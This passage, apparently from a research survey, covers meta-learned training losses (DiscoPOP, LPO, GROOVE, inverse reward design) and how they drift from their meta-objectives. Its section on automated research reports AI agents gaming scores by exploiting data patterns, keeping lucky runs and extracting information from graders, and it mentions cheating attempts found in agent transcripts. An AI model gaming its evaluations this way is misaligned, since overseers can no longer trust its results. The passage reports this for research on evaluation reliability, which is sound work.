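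Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article on a topic increased a user's interest in it, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. The experiment compared 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, using the accuracy of click predictions as the outer score. The outer loop raised accuracy faster, but the user base and users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Some of that change would accompany any accurate recommender, but at equal accuracy there was more change with the outer loop than without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Context swapping barely affected the change, probably because the copies of the service became so different that each needed different recommendations.

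Population-based training has more control over the models than a search for a loss does, because it copies the weights of successful models. A loss that trains every new model from scratch would have to produce the unwanted behaviour each time. The experiments are therefore indirect evidence about learned losses, and the news service is a crude model whose results depend on how fast users change. Still, the experiments show that adding an outer loop can change behaviour even when designers choose a reasonable score and leave the inner loss unchanged. Accuracy measured the result fairly but did not distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable ways of achieving it.

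### GPT-4 as author and judge

The search that produced DiscoPOP used GPT-4 in two roles. As author, GPT-4 received the code for a few established losses, with their scores, and wrote a new loss as a Python function. The function could use the four log-probabilities that the model in training and a fixed reference model gave to the preferred and rejected answers. If the code failed a basic check, GPT-4 got the error message and tried again. Lu and colleagues then trained a model on each valid loss, which took about half an hour per loss on eight processors.

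GPT-4 graded the model's answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions from 0 to 10. Lu and colleagues justify using these grades in place of human opinions because the grades correlate highly with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chat models' answers. But this search required GPT-4 to distinguish losses whose grades differed by a few hundredths of a point, and a judge that can rank chat models may not be able to do that.

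The formulas depend mainly on one quantity, ρ. It is 0 at the start of training, when the model equals the reference, and rises as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The standard hand-written loss, direct preference optimization (DPO), is log(1 + e^(−βρ)), where β is a setting that people choose. It always falls as ρ rises. DiscoPOP is

(1 − s) · log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + s · e^(−βρ)

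where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−βρ/0.05)) moves the weight from the first penalty to the second as ρ grows.

With β = 0.05, the value in every run of the search, this formula gives a loss of about 0.85 at ρ = 0. The loss has a local minimum of 0.79 at ρ = −2.4 and a local maximum of 0.88 at ρ = 1.4, after which it falls steadily. At the start of training, its slope therefore pushes the model towards the *rejected* answer. Even so, when the researchers trained a model on film reviews, 92% of the pairs lay beyond the maximum. Lu and colleagues suggest that pairs with doubtful labels may get stuck around the minimum, since the two reviews in the few pairs between the minimum and the maximum were unusually similar in quality.

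The feature becomes harmful when β changes. The loss depends only on the product βρ, so at β = 0.01 the curve is five times as wide, with the dip at about −12 and the hump at about 7. A model trained at this setting to write positive film reviews wrote mostly negative ones. Lu and colleagues think it got stuck in the dip. This looks like a goal failure, because the model learned the reverse of the preferences in its data. At β = 2.5 and above, training broke down numerically, which is a learning failure. The search could not have penalised either failure, because it never varied β.

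Even at the usual β, the search score was a poor guide to which loss to keep. The table compares DPO with the seven discovered losses that the researchers singled out. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of instructions on which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's own. For Reddit posts, the comparison was with summaries that people had chosen.

| Loss | MT-Bench (search score) | AlpacaEval | Summaries |
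|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.2 | 88 |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7 | 85 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.1 | 82 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1 | 89 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.6 | 85 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.3 | 86 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.2 | 88 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.2 | 80 |

The loss with the highest search score, DBAQL, did no better than DPO on either new task. DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven in the search. All the discovered losses scored within 0.08 of each other on MT-Bench, and two models trained with the same DPO loss, one by Lu and colleagues and one released earlier, also differed by 0.08. The search could find a group of promising losses, but much of the ranking within that group was probably due to noise.

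Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP from this group partly for its consistent results on new tasks and partly for its unusual shape. Because those results helped to select it, it might do less well in a fresh test. The results are good but not uniformly better than DPO's. DiscoPOP's win rate on AlpacaEval was about two percentage points higher, with a standard error of about one point on each figure, and the two were level on summaries.

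The new tasks also used nearly the same judge as the search. GPT-4 models decided both comparisons in the table, so a loss that trained models to write answers that GPT-4 scores highly but people dislike could do well on both. AlpacaEval's judge tends to favour long answers, so one version of the benchmark corrects for length. A search on uncorrected grades could reward a loss for producing long answers. Only the film-review test was scored differently, by a program that classifies sentiment. On that test, DiscoPOP earned more reward than DPO at values of β between 0.025 and 0.1.

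The researchers also measured, without a judge, how often models ranked the preferred answer in held-out pairs above the rejected one. DiscoPOP did worst of the four losses compared, although GPT-4 graded its answers above those of DPO. The two measures therefore rank DiscoPOP and DPO in opposite orders, and neither measures the approval of actual users.

### Exact scores on a cheaper task

*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, by Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, avoids the doubtful judge by searching on a task with an exact score. A simulated four-legged ant that already walks well must learn to walk without using one leg. It trains on 1,280 pairs of better and worse movements and never receives the true reward, which serves as the meta-objective. Each round of the search trains 256 ants on slightly different losses. This takes far less compute than fine-tuning language models,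 but it is unclear whether an ant is a good model of a chat assistant.

For the ant, a learned loss that did well on one dataset could fail on a slightly different one. Ants trained with a loss found on pairs of mixed quality, where both movements might be good or both bad, earned a reward of 3,153 on such data, more than with any hand-written loss. When the researchers swapped the labels of 30% of the pairs in an ordinary dataset, ants trained with the same loss earned −3,967, against 2,049 for simple imitation of the movements marked as better. A more flexible loss, found on the noisy data, led to a reward of 3,417 on that data and also did well in every other setting. The meta-objective was the same exact reward each time, so the difference came from the data and the family of formulas.

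Alfano and colleagues then tried the frozen losses on language models. The less flexible losses, which had turned out to be variants of a known hand-written loss, performed about as well as that loss. The more flexible ones, which had done better on the ant, did poorly. Part of the reason may be that the ant data included most situations the ant would meet, whereas preference data cover only a tiny part of what a language model can write, which makes it riskier to optimize hard on the recorded pairs. The ant search had also used the learned function only over a narrow range of log-probabilities, and the function's shape was irregular outside that range.

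The researchers then designed a loss by hand, and it did better. It first trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, then gradually shifts to comparing the two answers in each pair. With its best schedule, it had the highest win rate in all three language-model tests, including one where it scored 41.6% against 32.8% for DPO. After correction for answer length, DPO won one of the three. The judge was again a language model, Llama 3.1.

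### AI agents that search for training methods

In 2026, researchers used AI agents to run the outer loop, allowing them to change almost any part of training, including the loss, the data and the order of the steps. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a search in which language models proposed ideas and an automated system ran them. After ten rounds, its best method for mathematics training scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard algorithm. Its best recipe for training a small language model from scratch took 19.7 minutes instead of 35.9. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the criteria were a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a fixed set of problems and the time a 124-million-parameter model took to reach a validation loss of 3.28. Both gains are therefore measured by the criteria the search was optimizing. The second criterion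 also resembles the early scores that Wu and colleagues warned about, because the recipe that reaches 3.28 fastest may not be the best for longer training.

Choices that raise such a score can hurt performance at a larger scale. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent first tuned a 5.8-million-parameter image classifier on CIFAR-10. It found that switching off label smoothing, which changes the loss by making the target answers less certain, gained 0.13 percentage points. With a 22-million-parameter model on CIFAR-100, switching it back on gained 0.30 points. The effect of mixup, which trains on blends of two images, reversed in the same way. The agent kept its old settings and re-checked them only after a person prompted it.

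One search that bears directly on alignment has been tested more widely. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents search for ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They scored methods by the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

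The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. In that case nobody would have the correct labels, so nobody could compute the score. Wen and colleagues chose the stand-in because it allows automatic grading.

The agents had searched for methods using judgements of chat answers, and not all of the winning methods worked elsewhere. The best method also worked on mathematics and code with only its settings changed. A second worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relied on what the strong model could judge without training, and the model judged code badly. A third, tried on Anthropic's own training system with Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

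The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data, some kept lucky runs, and some extracted information from the grading system. None of the researchers had predicted these methods, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them. Held-back test questions did not always expose these methods. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited accidental patterns also scored well on questions from a different source or of a different difficulty, because those questions contained the same patterns. A test on new data can therefore miss a fault in the meta-objective if the new data share it.

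Anthropic reported better transfer in August 2026. Claude searched for training methods against ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and flattery, and Anthropic scored each method by how much it closed the gap between a model's score and a perfect score on public benchmarks. The methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. They still worked on benchmarks Claude had not seen during the search, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours. Anthropic's full alignment training, which the released model went through, closed 72%.

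The search rejected methods that damaged general abilities, and another AI agent read each proposal before it ran. A later check of about 1,600 transcripts found attempts to cheat in 39. These precautions make it less likely that the gains came from gaming the benchmarks. But Anthropic tested only a limited set of abilities, so an accepted method may have damaged others. It also did not test whether the improvements survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a production model would normally undergo.

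## Methods for keeping a learned loss tied to its meta-objective

Most methods that could keep a learned loss close to its meta-objective come from research with other aims, such as faster reinforcement learning or safer hand-written rewards, so much of the evidence for them is indirect. Engineers can use some before or during the search for a loss, and others only once the loss is finished.

### Limiting the search to losses with a guarantee

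The guarantee for potential-based shaping rewards holds in every environment. *Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, 2022) proves a similar guarantee for mirror learning, the scheme that LPO follows. Each update maximises the expected advantage minus the drift D, which must never be negative and must have zero value and zero slope at the current policy.

A game with one state and two actions shows why these conditions matter. Going left earns 1, going right earns 0, and the agent currently goes left half the time. Raising the probability of going left by δ also raises the expected reward by δ. With a drift of 10δ², the rule maximises δ − 10δ². The best step is δ = 0.05, so after ten updates the agent always goes left. A drift of 1,000δ² would only make this slower. But a penalty of 2|δ| has a slope at δ = 0 and outweighs the gain from even the smallest change, so the agent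 never moves, which is a learning failure. If the drift D were −8δ² for steps to the right and zero for steps to the left, subtracting it would reward the agent for moving right. Always going right would then score −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 and always going left would score 0.5, so the rule would select the worse action, which is a goal failure.

Under the theorem, the expected return never falls from one update to the next and approaches the best possible return as the updates continue. A rule may also limit how far the policy can move in one update. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this limit, the neighbourhood, as a hard constraint and the drift as a softer penalty. The neighbourhood must always leave room for a small step in any direction. *SeeUPO* (2026) applies the framework to agentic reinforcement learning, and its guarantees also depend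 on both the drift and the neighbourhood.

The proof assumes that the agent knows the true advantages, finds the exact maximum at every update, can set its action probabilities separately in each state, and has some chance of sampling every state. A neural-network agent meets none of these assumptions. It estimates advantages from limited experience, takes a few gradient steps, and may never visit some states. The theorem also doesn't specify how many updates the agent needs to become good. Kuba and colleagues confirmed its predictions only in three tiny games, with one run per algorithm. They also point out that PPO belongs to the family, while an early variant that kept rescaling its penalty does not and worked poorly. This fits the theory, but they already knew how both algorithms had performed.

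In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) found LPO by searching for the drift D. Their drift is a small neural network whose inputs are computed from the advantage and the ratio r between the new and old probabilities of an action. These inputs are all zero when r = 1, and the network has no constant terms, so its output there is also zero. A last step subtracts a tiny number and replaces any negative result with zero, which makes the drift flat around r = 1. Every set of weights the search can try therefore gives a valid drift.

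The search scored each candidate by the final return of simulated ants trained with it for 30 million steps. LPO beat PPO on most of the other robot tasks, even though these used different training lengths and settings. A second search used several tasks but started from a random network instead of one close to PPO. The drift it found did much worse than LPO, although it had the same guarantee. A drift can therefore meet the conditions and still lead to slow learning. Lu and colleagues also warn that LPO may have overfitted to details of the PPO code it was built on.

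To the extent that its assumptions hold, mirror learning narrows the search gap by preventing the learned part of the rule from introducing a new goal. The specification gap remains, because an agent will maximise a badly chosen reward just as reliably as a good one. The training gap also remains, because a network may act badly in states the agent never visited. The method also needs rewards in the new environment to compute the advantage, so it cannot help with the reward-free losses of *Evolved Policy Gradients*.

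### Choosing tasks that expose weaknesses

For losses without a guarantee, the choice of meta-training tasks matters more. Varied tasks helped LPG and DiscoRL, but choosing tasks at random is inefficient if the most revealing ones are rare. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) meta-trained an LPG-type rule on grid worlds using GROOVE, a method in which a program picks the tasks on which the current rule is weakest.

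GROOVE trains two agents on each level, one with the learned rule and one with A2C, a hand-written algorithm. The level's score is A2C's final return minus the learned rule's. An impossible level scores zero because both agents fail, whereas picking the levels with the lowest returns would fill the search with impossible levels. GROOVE reuses high-scoring levels for later agents, along with new random levels.

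On new grid worlds, agents trained with LPG earned less than 75% of A2C's return on nearly three times as many levels as agents trained with GROOVE did. The two rules were about equal on the levels where each did best. GROOVE did better than LPG on 39 Atari games, worse on 17 and the same on one, but both rules did worse than the best hand-designed algorithms.

Jackson and colleagues also compared the learned rule with perfect play, which they could compute for grid worlds. This worked less well than comparing it with A2C. They suspect that the comparison with perfect play singles out levels that are too hard to learn in the available time. However, comparing the rule with A2C will not reveal a weakness that both share.

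These tests measured returns, so they mostly concern learning failures. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies goal failures in trained policies rather than learned losses, but its argument also applies to the maze loss. Suppose 1% of the meta-training mazes have a blue door and a red key. A loss that favours colour then scores 0.99, and a search that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may keep it. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable score, and this loss has a regret of 1 in those rare mazes. A program that looks for high regret would keep selecting them until the loss no longer scored well.

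Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal on every mix of levels, because the program that picks the levels could have picked that mix. The guarantee is weaker for a learned loss because there may be no single loss that is best for every task, so even a perfect search could leave the worst-case regret well above zero.

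In the experiments, a simulated mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. With random sampling, the mouse learned to run to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. With the regret-based methods, 1% was enough to prevent this failure, and some methods needed even less. If the cheese was always in the corner, a program could prevent the failure only by editing levels to move the cheese.

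A regret-based method can do worse than random sampling if it estimates regret badly. This happened to one method in another game, where mice had to collect keys and open chests. The method estimated the best possible return on a level from the highest return seen so far. Good returns were rare on the most revealing levels, so the estimate was often too low there.

Adversarial task selection narrows the part of the search gap that comes from unrepresentative tasks. It requires a generator that can produce the revealing tasks and a meta-objective that is right about them. For example, a generator that paints every door red will never expose the flaw in the maze loss. If the meta-objective is faulty in unusual situations, the program may direct the search towards them, so the specification gap could do more harm. New models may still learn the wrong thing from a good loss, but engineers can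 also select tasks adversarially during ordinary training, as in the mouse experiments.

### Applying the meta-objective after the search

The outer loop can also keep running while the final model trains. *Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from an ML³ loss. After each of the model's training steps, the method computes the task loss on another batch and adjusts φ to lower it. It uses the same formulas as ML³ but doesn't reset the model to random weights after every step, so the learned loss changes as the model improves.

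The table shows the average percentage of wrong answers over ten runs. "Adapted learning rate" is a control in which the researchers kept cross-entropy and adjusted only the learning rate during training.

| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Fixed ML³ loss | Adapted learning rate | Adapted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 10.36 | 10.24 | 9.66 | 9.03 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN-C | 10.30 | 10.15 | 6.72 | 8.35 |
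| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.71 | 8.83 | 8.66 | 7.88 |
| CIFAR-10, SqueezeNet | 12.26 | 11.62 | 11.73 | 10.83 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 30.46 | 31.08 | 22.88 | 26.68 |
| SVHN (house numbers), WideResNet | 5.12 | 5.00 | 3.67 | 4.41 |

The adapted loss did better than the fixed one in all of these cases and in six simpler ones. On California house prices, training with the fixed loss gave nearly twice the error of training with squared error, while the adapted loss did slightly better than squared error. In three rows of the table, however, adapting only the learning rate worked best. Raymond and colleagues think the original learning rates were poor in those cases, so better step sizes may also explain much of the adapted loss's gain there.

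Scoring a fixed loss over more steps helped much less than adapting the loss during training. With AllCNN-C, extending the inner loop from 1 step to 20 lowered the error from 10.15% to 9.74%, compared with 8.35% for the adapted loss. But each update to the adapted loss still accounts for only one step ahead. Wu and colleagues had found short-horizon bias even with a moving window of five steps, so continual updating probably reduces the bias without removing it. Late in training, some of the adapted losses went flat, which more or less halted learning. Raymond and colleagues note that this can prevent overfitting but can also stop training too soon.

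The extra computation increased the total time for CIFAR-100 from 8.8 hours to 50.5. Raymond and colleagues suggest updating the loss only once every 100 to 1,000 steps.

In these experiments, the loss was first learned on the same dataset it was later used for, so the only shift was from early to late training. The method should also help with new tasks if the task loss is available. For example, it would correct the weight on colour in the maze with a blue door and a red key.

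In *What is inner alignment?*, Leike proposes retraining when the distribution changes, using a reward that people trust on the new distribution. He had trained policies in mind, but to apply this to a learned loss, engineers would watch for a shift, restart the outer loop under the new conditions, and train new models. Leike adds that in high-stakes settings the system has to explore safely before the update is ready. The update also has to be fast enough, because a system that changes its own surroundings may cause new shifts before retraining catches up.

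The shift may be hard to detect. A longer run caused the hopper's crash in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, and a higher learning rate broke the toy loss, but the task had not changed in either case. A monitor that only compares new data with old data could miss both. A more direct check is to train a few models under the new conditions and compute the meta-objective on them. If the loss fails on 10% of the new tasks, a random sample of 30 tasks has about a 96% chance of including at least one failure. This check takes much less compute than a new search, but it cannot repair the loss.

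All of these checks and updates need a meta-objective that people can still measure and trust in the new setting, and often there isn't one. The meta-objective in the sine-wave experiment, for example, needed the true frequency, and other scores arrive too late to be useful. The learned loss is most valuable in these cases because it stands in for the missing score, but without that score people cannot correct the loss. If a score is available but is a poor proxy, like GPT-4's grades on work it cannot judge, more updates will fit the loss more closely to the proxy's errors.

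Leike accepts this dependence. In his view, retraining reduces inner alignment to problems that people already have to solve for outer alignment, such as reliably evaluating what a system does. Continuing to use the meta-objective can thus narrow the search gap a great deal, but only to the extent that people have dealt with the specification gap. The training gap remains, since a model can do well on every example that the outer loop scores and still fail on others.

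### Remaining uncertain about the goal

When nobody can measure the goal in a new setting, a system can still treat the goal as uncertain. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows one way to do this for hand-written rewards. In its main example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward does not penalise lava. If the robot later encounters lava and optimises the reward as written, it drives straight through.

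The reward for a route is w·φ, where φ counts how much of each terrain the route crosses and w gives each terrain a weight. Alice writes the weights w̃. The robot assumes that she chose them because they led to good behaviour on her training map, and it estimates the true weights w by

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief before seeing the reward, φ̃ is the average terrain count of the routes that w̃ produces on the training map, and β expresses how good Alice is at choosing rewards. Z(w) adjusts for how well other possible rewards would have done. Since the training map has no lava, the lava entry of φ̃ is always zero, and the weight on lava affects the formula only through P(w). The robot is therefore as uncertain about lava after seeing Alice's reward as it was before.

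The robot then has to account for this uncertainty when it plans. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 points and each step subtracts 1. A detour takes eight steps and scores 2. The direct route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and scores 6 plus the unknown weight on lava. If the robot considers weights of −20, 0 and 20 equally likely, the direct route has the higher average score, 6 against 2. But its worst possible score is −14, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

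In another experiment, similar to the maze with the red key, two sensors always agreed about the terrain in training, but on the test map some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot went to these squares, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors agreed on.

The method reliably avoided these problems when the robot had a clear label for every type of terrain. It also worked when the robot saw only 50 raw numbers per square and had no label for lava, provided the reward was a linear function of those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first assigned every square, including lava, to a known type of terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and they suggest that robots should ask the designer about unfamiliar things.

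Engineers using this approach for a learned loss would have to infer something different, because they already know the meta-objective, whereas Alice's true goal was hidden. They would need to infer which of the losses that scored well in meta-training would also serve the meta-objective elsewhere. They could therefore keep many high-scoring losses instead of one and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty.

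For the maze, they might keep losses with a and b equal to 0.2 and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.8 and 0.2. Ending at a red door earns 1 under all three. Ending at a blue door or a red key earns between 0.2 and 0.8, and the losses rank the two differently. The training program could then skip the update or ask a person. This works only if the search keeps losses that differ enough. If every surviving loss gives more weight to colour, they will all rank the red key above the blue door.

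*Inverse Reward Design* also assumes that the robot's response to each possible reward is known. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists the other requirements as the reward the designer chose, the set it came from, and a prior belief about the true reward. For a learned loss, finding the response to one candidate takes a whole training run. The outer loop has already done many such runs, so engineers could reuse its scores if they kept both the scores and a record of the tasks, models and training lengths. A prior over the weights of a neural loss is harder to justify, because people can't interpret individual weights. Even with linear rewards and small maps, *Inverse Reward Design* needed approximations to do the calculation.

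Running separate searches for a loss on different families of tasks could provide more evidence than a single search. A search in mazes with green doors, for instance, would not select for a loss that favours red. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) takes a similar approach to rewards, letting a designer write a separate reward for each environment and combining them into one estimate of the true reward.

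This kind of uncertainty can limit the damage from the search gap by making the system stop where it lacks evidence, but it does not close the gap. Inverse reward design is also relevant to the specification gap when applied to the meta-objective itself, since the meta-objective is written by hand, like Alice's reward. The training gap remains, because even an agent trained on a cautious signal may generalise badly.

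### Reading the loss

Engineers can also examine the loss before they train anything with it. LPO is a favourable case because its drift depends on only two quantities, the ratio r and the advantage A. Lu and colleagues plotted how strongly the rule pushes r up or down for each combination of the two and found two main patterns. They turned these into a formula, f, for the drift of a single action:

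- if A ≥ 0: f = max(0, (r − 1)A − 2·tanh((r − 1)A/2))
- if A < 0: f = max(0, A·log r − 0.6·tanh(A·log r/0.6))

The new policy maximises the average of rA − f. For an action with A = −1, which did worse than average, rA − f is highest at r ≈ 0.56. The objective therefore favours cutting the action's probability by nearly half but discourages cutting it further, so the agent keeps trying actions that have looked bad so far. For good actions, the incentive to raise r fades gradually, whereas in PPO it ends abruptly at a fixed ratio.

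The researchers tested this reading by training agents with the formula in place of the network. These agents did about as well as LPO's, which is good evidence, and better evidence than a plot alone, that the two patterns explain LPO's success on those tasks. The researchers also proved that the formula meets the conditions of mirror learning for every r and A. The formula leaves out some sharp spikes near r = 1, which they took to be artefacts of the network. Adding the spikes back did not improve performance, though they might still matter in untested environments.

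A readable formula can reveal a wrong target. Anyone who sees −(0.2d + 0.8c) and knows that c stands for red will notice that the maze loss is lower for red keys than for blue doors. But an engineer cannot tell from the formula whether a particular model will learn well from it. DiscoPOP's dip, for example, is visible in a plot, but researchers needed training runs to find the values of β at which it did harm.

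Formulas differ in how easy they are to read. Goldie and colleagues rated rules written by a language model as the most interpretable, partly because the model explains each proposal in plain words, though the explanation still needs checking against the code. When they converted neural rules into formulas automatically, the results often contained too many constants to show clearly what the rules did. They did not try to convert LPG, because a formula covering 20 steps of its 19 inputs would have had about 380 variables. Inspection is therefore hardest for the most flexible losses, which can also go wrong in the most ways.

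Reading the learned loss can expose parts of the search gap before any model trains on that loss. It can also help with the specification gap if an odd term shows designers that their meta-objective rewarded something they did not want. It reveals little about the training gap, since the error may arise only in the model.

A learned loss is also hard to inspect when it is continually updated. Raymond and colleagues plotted their adapted losses at intervals and found that many penalized large errors heavily at first and more mildly later. Checking the starting loss would not have covered the later versions. The conditions of mirror learning avoid this problem if the network's structure enforces them, as it does in LPO, because they then hold after every update.
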